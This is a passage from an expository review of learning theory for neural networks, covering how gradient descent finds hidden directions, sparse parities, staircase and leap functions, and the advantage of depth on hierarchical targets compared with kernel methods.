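When the target depends on several directions, a network must find all of them, and some may be much easier to find than others. Directions found early can help reveal later ones. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends the generative exponent to this case by using the exponent of the hardest stage. The number of examples needed is again of order d^(k*/2) or d, whichever is larger, although the constant may grow exponentially with the number of directions. The exponent is at most 2 for most common targets, including all polynomials and intersections of half-spaces.

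Zhang and colleagues prove that an ordinary two-layer network can nearly reach this limit. They start the hidden weights very small, with an s that is approximately quadratic near zero. Each gradient step then multiplies every wⱼ by nearly the same matrix,

M = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where ℓᵢ is the derivative of the loss on example i when the network outputs zero. Repeated multiplication by a matrix is power iteration, a standard way to find leading eigenvectors. In M, the relevant directions have eigenvalues of order 1 and the noise has eigenvalues of about √(d/N). A random wⱼ starts with an overlap of only 1/√d with each relevant direction, but every step increases the signal relative to the noise by a factor of about √(N/d).

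After T steps, the signal dominates if N exceeds about d^(1+1/T). For one step, this is the d² of the 2022 theorem. With d = 10,000, the threshold falls from 100 million for one step to a million for two and 100,000 for four. But after too many steps, all the hidden units point along one direction and the network loses the others, because power iteration also strengthens the largest relevant eigenvalue relative to the rest. Stopping after about √(log d) steps balances the two effects, and the required N then grows only slightly faster than d.

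The theorem requires a loss that makes all the relevant directions visible in M at once. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a target that is, up to scale, the sum of He₄ applied to each of two coordinates. Both coordinates are invisible in M under the squared error. With d between 200 and 500, networks trained on the squared error found neither direction, even with 80 examples per dimension. The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, which limits the influence of large labels. With the Huber loss, the best unit's overlap with one of the two directions rose from near 0 to near 1 at around 20 examples per dimension.

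*A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that strong label noise can create a large gap between what can be learned from the data in principle and what efficient algorithms can learn, even for targets whose generative exponent suggests no such gap. For targets that are sums of several hidden units, the same mechanism makes it hard to tell the individual units apart.

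### Finding the direction inside a prompt

Language models can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compares fixed and learned features in a small version of this problem. Each prompt contains L labelled examples of a single-index target, followed by a new input x₀ whose label the model must predict. The direction u changes from task to task, while g stays the same and has a nonzero linear part.

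Both learners use one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism transformers use to combine the items in their input. The kernel learner computes a fixed list of D polynomial features h(x) and predicts (1/L) Σᵢ yᵢ h(x₀)ᵀW h(xᵢ), where W is a trained matrix. The feature learner applies attention to the raw inputs, computing t = (1/L) Σᵢ yᵢ x₀ᵀW xᵢ, and then passes t through a trained function of one variable. If W is close to a multiple of the identity, t is proportional to the inner product of x₀ with the average of yᵢxᵢ. That average, which also drives the first gradient step when the target has a linear part, is close to μ₁u.

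Gu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited pretraining on many tasks, the kernel learner needs prompts of about dᵏ examples to recover the degree-k part of the target. The feature learner recovers all degrees together from about d examples. For a target with three quarters of its variance at degree 1 and the rest at degree 2, the paper's formulas give errors of about 0.28 for the kernel learner and 0.05 for the feature learner when d is large and prompts contain 32d examples.

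The experiments used this target with d = 32, prompts of 1,024 examples and only 24 different tasks in pretraining. The kernel learner's list contained all 559 features of degrees 1 and 2, so it could represent the target exactly.

| Pretraining prompts | Tasks tested | Feature learner's error | Kernel learner's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 36,864 | seen in pretraining | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| 36,864 | new | 0.421 | 0.675 |
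| 1,200,000 | seen in pretraining | 0.046 | 0.037 |
| 1,200,000 | new | 0.354 | 0.657 |

The kernel learner outperforms the feature learner on familiar tasks when pretraining is long and there are few tasks. Its matrix W has about 312,000 entries, against 1,024 for the feature learner, so it can store more about each task but needs many more prompts. The advantage disappears as the number of tasks grows. On new tasks, the kernel learner does better only in a limited range of small pretraining sets, where the number of prompts is close to the feature learner's number of parameters and the feature learner overfits.

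The kernel learner can also do better when prompts are long. A longer prompt at test time always lowers the kernel learner's error, but it can raise the feature learner's error because the feature learner's one-variable function was fitted for prompts of the training length. If prompts are long in both training and testing, the kernel learner may again do better because its feature list contains the target. Most of the exact error predictions come from the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but they closely match the simulations.

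### Large steps, separate layers and Gaussian inputs

The one-step theorems describe an unrealistic algorithm, because few people train networks with a single large step that erases the initial weights. But alignment with u doesn't require such a step, since online gradient descent also reaches u through many small ones. The limit that Ba and colleagues proved doesn't apply to online gradient descent, because it holds for a fixed number of small steps, not a number that grows with d. Using only one step also puts the network at a disadvantage, because it then needs about d² examples for targets that it could learn from nearly d with a few more steps.

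Training the layers separately is a harder simplification to dismiss. Damian and colleagues (2022) left joint training as an open problem because the two layers then depend on each other in ways that are difficult to control. Zhang and colleagues still train the hidden layer first, then the output layer on separate data. In simulations, they trained both layers together with a standard optimizer on a quadratic target with two directions. As d increased, the number of examples needed to reach a given error came closer to growing in proportion to d. They also report that Montanari and Wang (2026) analysed gradient descent without these modifications and found the number of examples per dimension at which a network begins to align with a hard direction. But that result doesn't show that the network finds all the directions, so there is still no complete guarantee for joint training on targets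 this general.

The Gaussian assumption is more fundamental, because Stein's lemma removes every direction except u and wⱼ from the first step. With other inputs, the average gradient can have components unrelated to the target. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that their result still holds if each relevant direction combines many input coordinates, since such sums are approximately Gaussian. That argument fails for a target that depends on a few individual coordinates.

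Joshi and colleagues cover those targets for independent inputs with any common distribution. They count gradient queries, which are approximate averages of the gradient of a chosen loss, and allow worst-case errors in the answers. The number of queries needed can depend heavily on the loss. In one of their examples, the inputs are ±1, and the target multiplies each set of three among four unknown coordinates and adds the four products. Finding those coordinates takes on the order of d³ queries with the squared error but only about d with the absolute error.

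## Sparse Boolean targets: parities and staircases

A sparse Boolean target depends on only k of the d input bits, each of which is +1 or −1. If the relevant bits were known, the remaining problem would be small, since k bits have only 2ᵏ settings. Most of the difficulty is in finding them, which makes these targets a good test of feature learning. The hardest case is a parity, the product of the k bits. When the inputs are uniform, a parity is uncorrelated with any single bit and with any product of bits except the right one, so a learner that picks four of five relevant bits gets the same feedback as one that picks none.

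### Statistical queries and the search for k bits

A statistical query algorithm accesses the data only through averages. For each query, it chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of q over the data distribution, with an error of at most τ, the tolerance. Each query can depend on the earlier answers. Gradient descent fits this description approximately, because each entry of the gradient is an average over examples. An average over N examples has a typical error of about 1/√N, so a smaller tolerance corresponds to more data.

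When labels are ±1 and the learner knows the input distribution, correlational queries, which ask for E[y h(x)], are as powerful as general ones. Any q(x, y) equals

½(q(x, 1) + q(x, −1)) + y · ½(q(x, 1) − q(x, −1)),

and the first term doesn't involve the label.

The counting argument bounds how many parities one query can rule out. Parities are orthonormal, so the squared correlations of h with all of them add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can then have a correlation with h larger than τ. Zero is an acceptable answer for all the others, so a query answered with zero rules out at most 1/τ² candidates. With a tolerance of 0.1, each query rules out at most 100 of the 2,118,760 parities of five bits among 50, so the search can take more than 21,000 queries. A tolerance of 0.001 would let each query rule out up to a million parities, but estimating an average that precisely takes about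 a million examples. Either way, the number of queries times the number of examples per query has to be roughly the number of parities, which grows like dᵏ.

This bound applies to every architecture, because the argument doesn't depend on how the algorithm chooses its queries. Learning the features therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of sparse parities. The bound also needs no complexity assumption, because it follows from parities being orthogonal. Like the correlational bound for single-index targets, it assumes worst-case errors in the answers, not random ones.

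Algorithms that use individual labels exactly can do much better. A noiseless parity is a system of linear equations modulo 2, which Gaussian elimination solves in polynomial time. Elimination fails once some labels are wrong. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2003 conjecture by Alekhnovich that, with noisy labels, every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows like d raised to a power proportional to k. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this conjecture. A fast algorithm for noisy parities would refute it but would not affect the query bound.

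### Progress behind a flat loss

Ordinary networks come fairly close to the query bound, and the first gradient step on a hidden unit s(w·x) shows how. Up to sign and a constant, the gradient for weight wᵢ is E[y xᵢ s′(w·x)]. If bit i is relevant, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. Since s′(w·x) usually correlates more strongly with the shorter product, the relevant weights usually get larger gradients.

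Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap and compute it for a ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1. For this unit, s′(w·x) is 1 when at least half the bits are +1, and 0 otherwise. When d = 51 and k = 4, the gradient has size 0.00115 on the four relevant weights and 0.00007 on the other 47. Separating the two groups reliably takes several million examples. In general the gap is of order d^(−(k−1)/2), so about d^(k−1) examples are enough, up to logarithms.

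They turn this into a guarantee for two-layer ReLU networks that start from a special arrangement of ±1 weights and use batches of about dᵏ examples. The main advantage over a fixed list is in width, which grows like 2ᵏ and hardly depends on d, while a fixed list would need on the order of dᵏ features. The advantage in data is much smaller, since a kernel method also needs about dᵏ examples.

The experiments covered a much wider range of settings than the theorem. For d up to 30 and k up to 4, networks in 15 configurations learned parities at every batch size from 1 to 1,024, succeeding in at least a fifth of the trials at the best learning rate. These configurations included networks with only 10 ReLU units and a single unit with a sine nonlinearity. A small transformer and ReLU networks with k units also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16. On larger problems, the number of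 training steps grew faster than the power law that fitted the small ones.

In most runs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. There is evidence against explaining this as random search, in which the network drifts until it happens to hit the right bits. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but no run did in a million trials. The time to success depended strongly on the initial weights and much less on which examples the network saw. Widening the network gave diminishing returns, whereas a random search would speed up in proportion to the number of units searching in parallel. During the plateau, the largest change in any weight from its initial value kept growing steadily.

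An idealised network explains the sudden drop. Barak and colleagues split the input into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, and use the product of k linear functions, one per block. All weights start at 1, and training maximises the average of y f(x). With exact gradients, the irrelevant weights never move. Each relevant weight v grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, so for k = 3,

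dv/dt = v², which gives v = 1/(1 − t).

Suppose each block has 10,000 bits, so the irrelevant bits add noise of about 100. At t = 0.9, v has grown tenfold, but the error is still 49.97%. At t = 0.99, v is 100 and the error is 34%. At t = 0.999, v is 1,000 and the error is practically zero. v grows continuously, but the loss barely falls until the signal in each block is comparable to the noise.

### Inputs that reveal the relevant bits

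The search becomes much easier if the input distribution makes each relevant bit correlate with the label. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, use such a distribution, with k odd. In half the examples, all bits are uniform and independent. In the other half, the k relevant bits are either all +1 or all −1, and the rest are uniform. Since k is odd, the label there equals the relevant bits' shared value. Over the whole distribution, every relevant bit therefore has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, and the irrelevant bits have none.

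The first gradient step picks up this correlation. With reasonable probability, a hidden unit ends up with nearly equal weights on the relevant bits and near-zero weights on the rest, so it computes a function of the sum of the relevant bits. That sum determines the parity, and a linear combination of units that bend at different places can produce it. The rest of training is close to linear regression on these new features.

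Half the examples are easy for a linear predictor too, but the other half are still uniform parities. For k ≤ d/16 and any fixed list of p features with values between −1 and 1, Daniely and Malach prove that some choice of relevant bits leaves a hinge loss of at least

1/2 − √p B/(√2 · 2ᵏ),

where B is the maximum length of the weight vector. Predicting zero gives a hinge loss of 1. Getting well below 1/2 takes features or weights that are exponential in k, while the network's loss can be made small with polynomial width. The network guarantee allows k to grow only like d^(1/10), so doubling k takes 1,024 times as many bits. It also assumes exact gradients.

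Malach and colleagues make the initial signal much weaker. The input is uniform with probability 1 − α, and with probability α its bits are independent but biased, each with mean 1/2. In both cases, the label is the product of k bits. The network can learn from single bits only through the biased share of the data.

Over that share of the data, the average of y xⱼ is a product of independent means. The product has k − 1 factors of 1/2 if bit j is relevant, because the bit cancels, and k + 1 if it is irrelevant. Over all the data, the correlations are therefore α/2^(k−1) for relevant bits and α/2^(k+1) for irrelevant ones, a ratio of four to one. With d = 128, k = 7 and α = 0.1, they are 0.0016 and 0.0004.

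The network they construct starts with all its weights at zero, where it behaves like the linear predictor 2θ·x. One gradient step of the right size moves the relevant weights to 4/d and the others to 1/d. Even with the allowed errors in the gradient, the relevant weights are between 3/d and 5/d and the others between 0 and 2/d, so a threshold separates them. A fixed part of the network then cancels the linear part and outputs the product of all bits whose weights are at least 3/d, so the network computes the parity exactly after one step.

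A linear predictor picks up the same weak signal but can only add the bits, when the target is their product. For any list of p fixed features, some choice of relevant bits leaves a mean squared error of at least

1 − α − p/M,

where M is the number of possible parities and predicting zero gives an error of 1. In the example, M is about 95 billion, so even a billion features can leave an error of 0.889.

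The construction is artificial because the module that multiplies the selected bits is built in. Malach and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary two-layer network with 128 ReLU units on the same data, with d = 128 and k = 7. This network learned the parity when α was above zero, but no kernel with as many features as the network's tangent kernel could do much better than guessing.

### Must a tangent kernel do better than guessing?

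In the biased example, the tangent kernel at initialization is just a linear kernel. It performs badly, but slightly better than predicting zero. Malach and colleagues ask whether the tangent kernel at initialization does better than predicting zero whenever gradient descent succeeds. If so, one could think of gradient descent as amplifying something a fixed-feature method can already detect.

The answer is yes when the network outputs zero on every input at the start. Suppose training works with any gradient estimates that are within τ of the true gradient. If the first true gradient were shorter than τ, zero would be an acceptable estimate at every step, and the network would never move. So the first gradient has length at least τ. Moving the weights a distance a against it changes half the squared error of the linearized network by at most

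−aτ + a²C²/2,

where C bounds the size of the network's gradients and outputs. Choosing a = τ/C² lowers the mean squared error by at least τ²/C². The tangent kernel therefore has an edge of at least that size, which may be tiny but shrinks only polynomially when τ and 1/C do.

A network with a nonzero initial output can learn even when its tangent kernel has no edge. The counterexample uses parities of two or more bits. Most inputs are drawn uniformly and labeled correctly. The remaining fraction α of examples share a single input, which is +1 on the relevant bits and −1 on the others, and their labels are decided by coin flips. The average of each input bit therefore shows whether it is relevant, but no bit is correlated with the label.

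A network whose output starts at zero gets no useful signal from this, so Malach and colleagues start theirs with an output of −1 on every input. Its error on an example is then −1 − y. The gradient multiplies this error by the input, so the constant −1 contributes the average input to the gradient. After a small built-in offset, the gradient is again four times larger on the relevant weights, and one step selects them. The resulting network makes mistakes only on the coin-flip examples. But for any kernel chosen in advance, the advantage over guessing is exponentially small on some parity in the class, unless the kernel has exponentially many features or uses exponentially large weights.

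Knowing the input distribution restores the edge. One can run gradient descent with every label replaced by zero and record the weights at each step. These weights depend on the inputs but not on the true labels, so their tangent kernels count as fixed features. Malach and colleagues show that if training on the true labels succeeds, a kernel picked at random from this run has a polynomial edge on average. This doesn't help in the counterexample, because each parity comes with a different input distribution and the kernel has to be chosen before the distribution is known.

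| Network's initial output | Kernel may depend on the input distribution | Kernel fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero on every input | polynomial edge for the tangent kernel at initialization | polynomial edge for the same kernel |
| Not zero | polynomial edge for tangent kernels along the label-free path | edge can be exponentially small |

These results also explain why a better starting point doesn't let gradient descent learn uniform parities. When k grows with d, no polynomial-size kernel has a polynomial edge on all of these parities. Since the input distribution is known, the left column then implies that no polynomial-size network can learn them all in polynomially many steps from gradients of polynomial accuracy.

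The edge can also be used to compare separations between networks and kernels. Malach and colleagues surveyed the separations proved up to 2021 and found that in all the earlier ones, kernels still did substantially better than predicting zero. In most, the kernel's error also went to zero, but more slowly than the network's. The table gives their comparison for several targets, with errors scaled so that predicting zero has an error of 1.

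| Target | Network's error | Lower bound for kernels of polynomial size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One ReLU neuron with an offset | tends to 0, but proved without the offset | order 1/d⁸ |
| Sum of absolute values in d orthogonal directions | slightly below 1/d | order 1/d |
| A few selected bits plus a small multiple of their product | ε | about √ε |
| Deep network with quadratic units | tends to 0 | order 1/d^0.01 |
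| Parities in Daniely and Malach's mixture (hinge loss) | polynomially small | close to 1/2 |
| Biased parities | 0 | 1 minus a polynomially small edge |
| Parities revealed only by the inputs | ε | 1 minus an exponentially small edge |

The survey also found a gap in the argument based on Yehudai and Shamir's theorem. The theorem's lower bound requires the neuron to have an offset, but the guarantees for gradient descent covered neurons without one, so the two results together did not prove a separation. Malach and colleagues mention then-unpublished work that closes the gap.

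### Staircases and the leap

The target itself can also help the search, even on uniform inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare

x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where the three bits are unknown positions among d. Both targets have degree 3 and depend on the same number of bits. For a network, the second is much easier, because its lower-degree terms reveal the bits one at a time.

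The gradients show the order in which this happens. All the weights of a hidden unit start near zero, at about 1/√d. For the staircase, the term x₁ gives w₁ a steady push from the beginning. The push on w₂ comes mainly from the term x₁x₂ and is proportional to w₁, so it becomes strong once w₁ has grown. The push on w₃ comes largely from x₁x₂x₃ and is proportional to w₁w₂, so w₃ grows last. For the single product, the push on each weight is proportional to the product of the other two, which starts at about 1/d, so none of the three can grow quickly until the others have.

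A function has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each adds at most one new bit. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has it, because the single bits can come first and the long product adds nothing new. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ doesn't, because its second term adds two bits. Abbe and colleagues prove that wide two-layer networks in the mean-field regime can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function has this property. These networks can learn almost all functions with the property from that many examples.

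The exceptions have symmetries that the network can't break. One is x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄, which stays the same if we swap bits 1 and 2 and also swap bits 3 and 4. In the limiting dynamics, every hidden unit has w₁ = w₂ and w₃ = w₄. The network therefore gives x₁x₃ and x₂x₃ the same coefficient, although the target contains only the first. Drawing the target's four coefficients at random avoids the problem with probability 1.

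Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extend the idea to larger jumps. The leap of a function is the largest number of new bits that any term adds, when the terms are in the best possible order. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ adds one bit, then two, then four, so its leap is 4. They conjecture that online gradient descent on the squared error needs about d^(L−1) steps for a function with leap L, or about d if L is 1 or 2, up to logarithms. For targets of six bits, this gives

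| Target | Leap | Examples for a network | Examples for a kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ | d⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² | d⁶ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d | d⁶ |

The shorter terms of a staircase don't help a kernel learn the longest product. As with single-index targets, the counting argument applies to each degree separately. With d = 100 and N = 10,000, a kernel can explain on average at most 10,000/161,700, or 6%, of the variance of a product of three bits such as x₁x₂x₃, which leaves at least 94% unexplained. For the three-term staircase, the unexplained share is at least 31%, which is lower because the kernel may fit the first two terms. For both targets, a kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to reduce the error to near zero.

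The network needs an estimated d² or so examples to learn the single product and about d to learn the staircase. In a simulation by Abbe and colleagues, the target had four nested products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, with d = 100, and the network had 300 hidden units, with both layers trained together. The error fell in four drops, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, with plateaus between them. Each plateau is a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient stays close to zero until the network learns the next group of bits.

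The leap is defined for correlations with the raw labels, so it can overstate the difficulty if training uses the labels differently. For the three-term staircase,

y² = 3 + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₂x₃.

A learner could find all three bits at once, using the labels to find x₁ and their squares to find x₂ and x₃. Joshi and colleagues show that this matters when the learner must choose all its queries in advance, which is roughly like taking a single gradient step. With the squared error, such a learner needs about d⁴ queries for a four-term staircase, while one that can use earlier answers needs about d. With the absolute error, about d queries are enough in both cases. Transforming the labels doesn't help with a parity, because any function of a two-valued label is a constant plus a multiple of that label.

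The general law for the leap is still a conjecture. The 2023 proof covers a class of nested products on Gaussian inputs, where each product adds at least two to the degree, and it assumes that the layers are trained separately and the weights are kept within set limits. For uniform bits, Abbe and colleagues prove a matching lower bound of about d^L on the total complexity of correlational query algorithms. They conjecture that reusing examples could reduce the data needed to about d^(L/2) examples, or d if that is larger. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, networks that reused a training set much smaller than dᵏ learned parities, sometimes long after they had fitted every training label.

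The leap also doesn't measure how hard it is to compute a complicated function once its bits are known, which matters when the staircase is long. If the number of terms P grows slowly enough with d, a two-layer network still needs only polynomially many examples, while any kernel needs a number that grows faster than every fixed power of d. But the 2022 proof requires a number of examples that grows like exp(exp(P)) times d. Abbe and colleagues expect that two-layer networks need a number at least exponential in P, and that reducing this to a polynomial takes more layers.

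## Hierarchical targets and the role of depth

A hierarchical target is a composition of two functions. The first turns the input into a few intermediate values, and the second turns those values into the label. Both functions can be simple even when their composition is a high-degree polynomial in the input. A kernel method has to fit that polynomial all at once, while a deep network can fit the intermediate values in its lower layers and then learn only the second function. Staircase targets can also be learned in stages, but each stage adds a few input bits, whereas the intermediate values here can be nonlinear functions of the whole input.

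### A base signal and a composite signal

Allen-Zhu and Li proved in 2019 that ordinary training can exploit this structure. Their targets have k outputs and the form

H(x) = F(x) + αG(F(x)),

where F turns the d inputs into k numbers, G turns k numbers into k numbers, and α is small. Both F and G are small two-layer networks with smooth nonlinearities. The base signal F(x) makes up most of the output. The composite signal αG(F(x)) is more complicated but contributes less.

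The learner is a three-layer residual network, in which a connection adds the first hidden layer's output directly to the final output. With s(t) = max(0, t), it computes

h(x) = A s(Wx + b₁) and f(x) = h(x) + A s(Vh(x) + b₂).

Since h(x) consists of k numbers, the first hidden layer can fit F, and the second can fit αG with h(x) as its input. Stochastic gradient descent trains W, V and the offsets together, while A keeps its random initial values.

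The first theorem uses two numbers, C_F and C_G, that measure the size and smoothness of F and G separately. For any input distribution, the network reaches a mean squared error of δ with about C_F²/δ² examples, as long as δ is above about (αC_G)⁴. The complexity of the composition G(F(x)) doesn't appear in this bound.

Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate the difference with a degree-10 polynomial G, one of whose outputs could be z₁¹⁰ − z₂¹⁰. The inputs are Gaussian with variance 1/d per coordinate, and F(x) = (w₁·x, w₂·x), where both weight vectors have length √d. Then C_F² is of order d and C_G is roughly constant, so for a fixed α the network reaches an error of order α⁴ from about d examples. In the input coordinates, the composite signal G(F(x)) is a degree-10 polynomial with about 43 trillion possible coefficients when d = 100. Earlier guarantees applied to G(F(x)) as a single function and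 required about d¹⁰ examples to get well below an error of α². Even if the target were known to be a difference of two tenth powers, matrix sensing, the efficient method that the paper cites, would need about d⁵ examples.

The other two theorems are the lower bounds on the error from the counting argument, one for kernels with N examples and one for lists of p features. In both, F selects k of d uniform random bits, and every output of G is the product of the selected bits. There are (d choose k) possible selections. If N, for kernels, or p, for feature lists, is at most a thousandth of that number, the error stays above α²/16 on at least 99% of the targets.

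With α = d^(−0.1), the network reaches an error of α^3.9 with about d^1.8 examples, while the error of kernels stays above α²/16 even with d^(0.9k) examples. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the feature lists with the network by computing time. If k is large enough and the network trains in time T, even a list of T² features isn't enough, so computing the features for a single input would take longer than training the network.

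These results are for large d and k. The network's bound for this class is about k²d/α⁸ examples, which grows quickly as α shrinks. With α = 0.1, d = 1,000 and k = 5, the bound is about 2.5 trillion examples, while the kernel lower bound applies only up to about 8 billion, so the theorems don't prove a gap for these values. The gap also concerns only the composite signal, since kernels can learn the base signal too.

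In experiments, the difference appeared at much smaller sizes. The inputs had 30 bits, F gave the products of 15 neighbouring pairs, and each output of G was, up to sign, the product of the first four of those products. With α = 0.3, a model that misses the composite signal entirely has an error of 15 × 0.09 = 1.35. The residual network, with all layers trained on 500 examples, got below this error, but the tangent kernel, regression on the initial hidden features, and ordinary two-layer and three-layer networks did not. Since the ordinary three-layer network failed, the residual connection seems to matter here as well as the depth. The theorems don't explain this, because they compare the residual network only with fixed features.

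The small α is necessary too. When Allen-Zhu and Li made the base signal smaller than the composite signal, the residual network could hardly learn the composite signal.

### Why the layers train together

Training the first hidden layer, freezing it, and then training the second can leave a squared error of order α². The first layer can't represent the composite signal well, so after training alone it outputs something like F(x) + αR(x), where R is an error that can depend on x in complicated ways. The residual connection passes αR(x) straight to the output. The second layer receives only the k numbers in h(x) and may be unable to compute R(x) from them to cancel the error.

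If both layers keep training, the first can learn an R that the second can cancel. The second layer's input is still wrong by about α. Since G is smooth, G(h(x)) is also wrong by about α, and multiplying by α makes the output error about α². Squaring this gives the α⁴ in the first theorem.

More data doesn't remove this remaining error in the 2019 analysis. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, removed it and extended the theory to many layers. Their example of what goes wrong is the target

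x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

The lower layers should learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, which the higher layers can then reuse. But training the lower layers alone pushes them toward the best degree-4 fit to the whole target. For standard Gaussian inputs, that fit contains x₁²x₃² with coefficient 1.2 and x₂²x₃² with coefficient 2.4, although x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ doesn't involve x₃. These extra terms come from the best degree-4 approximation to the degree-8 part of the target.

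Once higher layers fit the degree-8 part, it no longer contributes to the training error. Gradient descent then removes the extra terms from the lower layers. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

Their theorem covers target networks with L layers in which every unit squares a weighted sum of earlier outputs, so layer ℓ has degree 2^ℓ. Both the width of layer ℓ and its weight α_ℓ in the output must fall quickly with depth. Under these conditions, a variant of stochastic gradient descent reaches any error ε with data and computing time polynomial in d/ε. Kernel methods and fixed feature maps need d to a power of order 2^L to reach even a modest error. L can grow with d, but more slowly than log log d, which is below 3 when d is a million.

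The theorem also bounds the error left in the lower layers' features. If the first ℓ layers together fit the target about as well as they can, the squared error in the features of an earlier layer j is at most of order (α_{ℓ+1}/α_j)². Suppose α₂ = 1, α₃ = 0.1 and α₄ = 0.01. With only layer 2 trained, the bound on the squared error in its features is about 0.01. Training layer 3 as well lowers that bound to about 0.0001.

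Something similar happens in image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Allen-Zhu and Li trained the first nine convolutional layers of a 34-layer network, froze them, and trained the rest, reaching 69.8% accuracy. When they froze only the first layer and let the other eight continue training, accuracy rose to 79.9%, about the same as training everything together. This correction changed the weights only slightly, and their average correlation with their uncorrected values was above 0.9. Their correlation with the random initial weights was at most 0.13, so this network was far from lazy.

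### A third layer for quadratic features

The 2019 theorem shows an advantage over kernels, but not over a trained network with fewer layers. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) proves an advantage over trained networks with fewer layers for targets of the form g(xᵀAx), where x is uniform on the sphere of radius √d. The quadratic feature xᵀAx is a weighted sum of products xᵢxⱼ. If A has many eigenvalues of similar size, the target depends on all d directions, so the guarantees for targets with few directions don't help.

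Their network first computes a long list of random features h(x), which never change. A second layer computes max(0, wᵢ·h(x) + bᵢ), and an output layer adds up the results. Training starts from wᵢ = 0 and takes one gradient step on these weights. Each wᵢ becomes a multiple of the average of f(x)h(x), where f is the target, so wᵢ·h(x′) is a multiple of

φ(x′) = E[f(x)K(x, x′)],

where K is the kernel of the random features. Every unit in the second layer now computes a function of the single number φ(x′). New random offsets and a regression on the output weights then fit g as a curve in one variable.

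The kernel multiplies the degree-k part of the target by a factor of order d⁻ᵏ, so the lowest degree dominates φ. The target is even in x, and after subtracting its mean, its lowest-degree part has degree 2. Nichani and colleagues show that this part is nearly proportional to xᵀAx, provided g has a nonzero average slope. They argue that when A has many eigenvalues of comparable size, xᵀAx is almost Gaussian and almost independent of any other quadratic feature uncorrelated with it.

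Kernel regression on the same random features has to undo the factors d⁻ᵏ, so the number of examples it needs depends on the smallest factor that matters. If g has degree p, it needs about d^(2p) examples. The gradient step only needs to detect the degree-2 part, which takes about d⁴ examples, or d² if the nonlinearity in h has no constant or linear part. With d = 100 and p = 4, the kernel needs about 10¹⁶ examples, while the network needs about 10⁸ or 10⁴, depending on the nonlinearity.

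*Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang and Nichani, 2023) replaces the quadratic feature with a polynomial of degree k from a large class. If the function g applied to this feature has degree q, a three-layer network needs about dᵏ examples, while kernels need about d^(kq). For a degree-4 function of a cubic feature, the network needs about d³ examples and kernels need about d¹². For a quadratic feature, the network needs about d² examples, which is the fewest possible.

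To compare two-layer and three-layer networks, Nichani and colleagues use a target that is zero unless more than half of the squared length of x lies in a chosen subspace with half the dimensions. Above that threshold, the target rises in proportion to the excess, so it equals max(0, xᵀAx) for a suitable A. They prove that a two-layer network can approximate this target closely only if its width or its largest weight grows faster than any power of d. Gradient descent with stable steps would take too long to produce such large weights, so a two-layer network of reasonable width can't learn the target efficiently. The three-layer network learns it from a polynomial number of examples.

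This separation between trained networks concerns depth itself, since the two-layer network may train all its weights. However, the guaranteed error of the three-layer network shrinks slowly, at order d^(−1/6), which reaches 0.1 only at d = 1,000,000. An earlier result of this type, for detecting whether a point lies outside a ball, needed about d³⁶ examples.

### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, study hierarchies with more levels, using a classification task that resembles a grammar. A class label generates one of its m possible strings of s high-level symbols. Each of these symbols generates one of its own m possible strings of s lower-level symbols, and so on for L levels. The input is the bottom row, with d = s^L symbols, and the learner must recover the label. The rules are random, but no string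 has two possible parents. Strings with the same parent are called synonyms.

With s = 2, L = 3 and eight each of classes, symbols and alternatives, an input is eight symbols long and there are 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. In general, the number of inputs grows exponentially with d.

Two-layer networks learned the task only when the training set contained a substantial fraction of all possible inputs. Convolutional networks with L + 1 layers needed about

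n_c m^L

examples, where n_c is the number of classes. In the case above, that is 4,096. Since d = s^L, the number is a power of d. Fully connected networks with more than L layers also did well. But deep networks in the lazy regime again needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the tree. So depth helps on this task only when the features can change.

The trained networks seem to work by finding synonyms. Cagnetta and colleagues replaced the strings in an input with synonyms and measured how much each layer's output changed, relative to how much it differs between two unrelated inputs. From the second layer on, the outputs became insensitive to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms at about n_c m^L examples, when the test error also fell. Recognising the synonyms at one level lets the network replace each string with a single symbol, which shortens the input by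 a factor of s.

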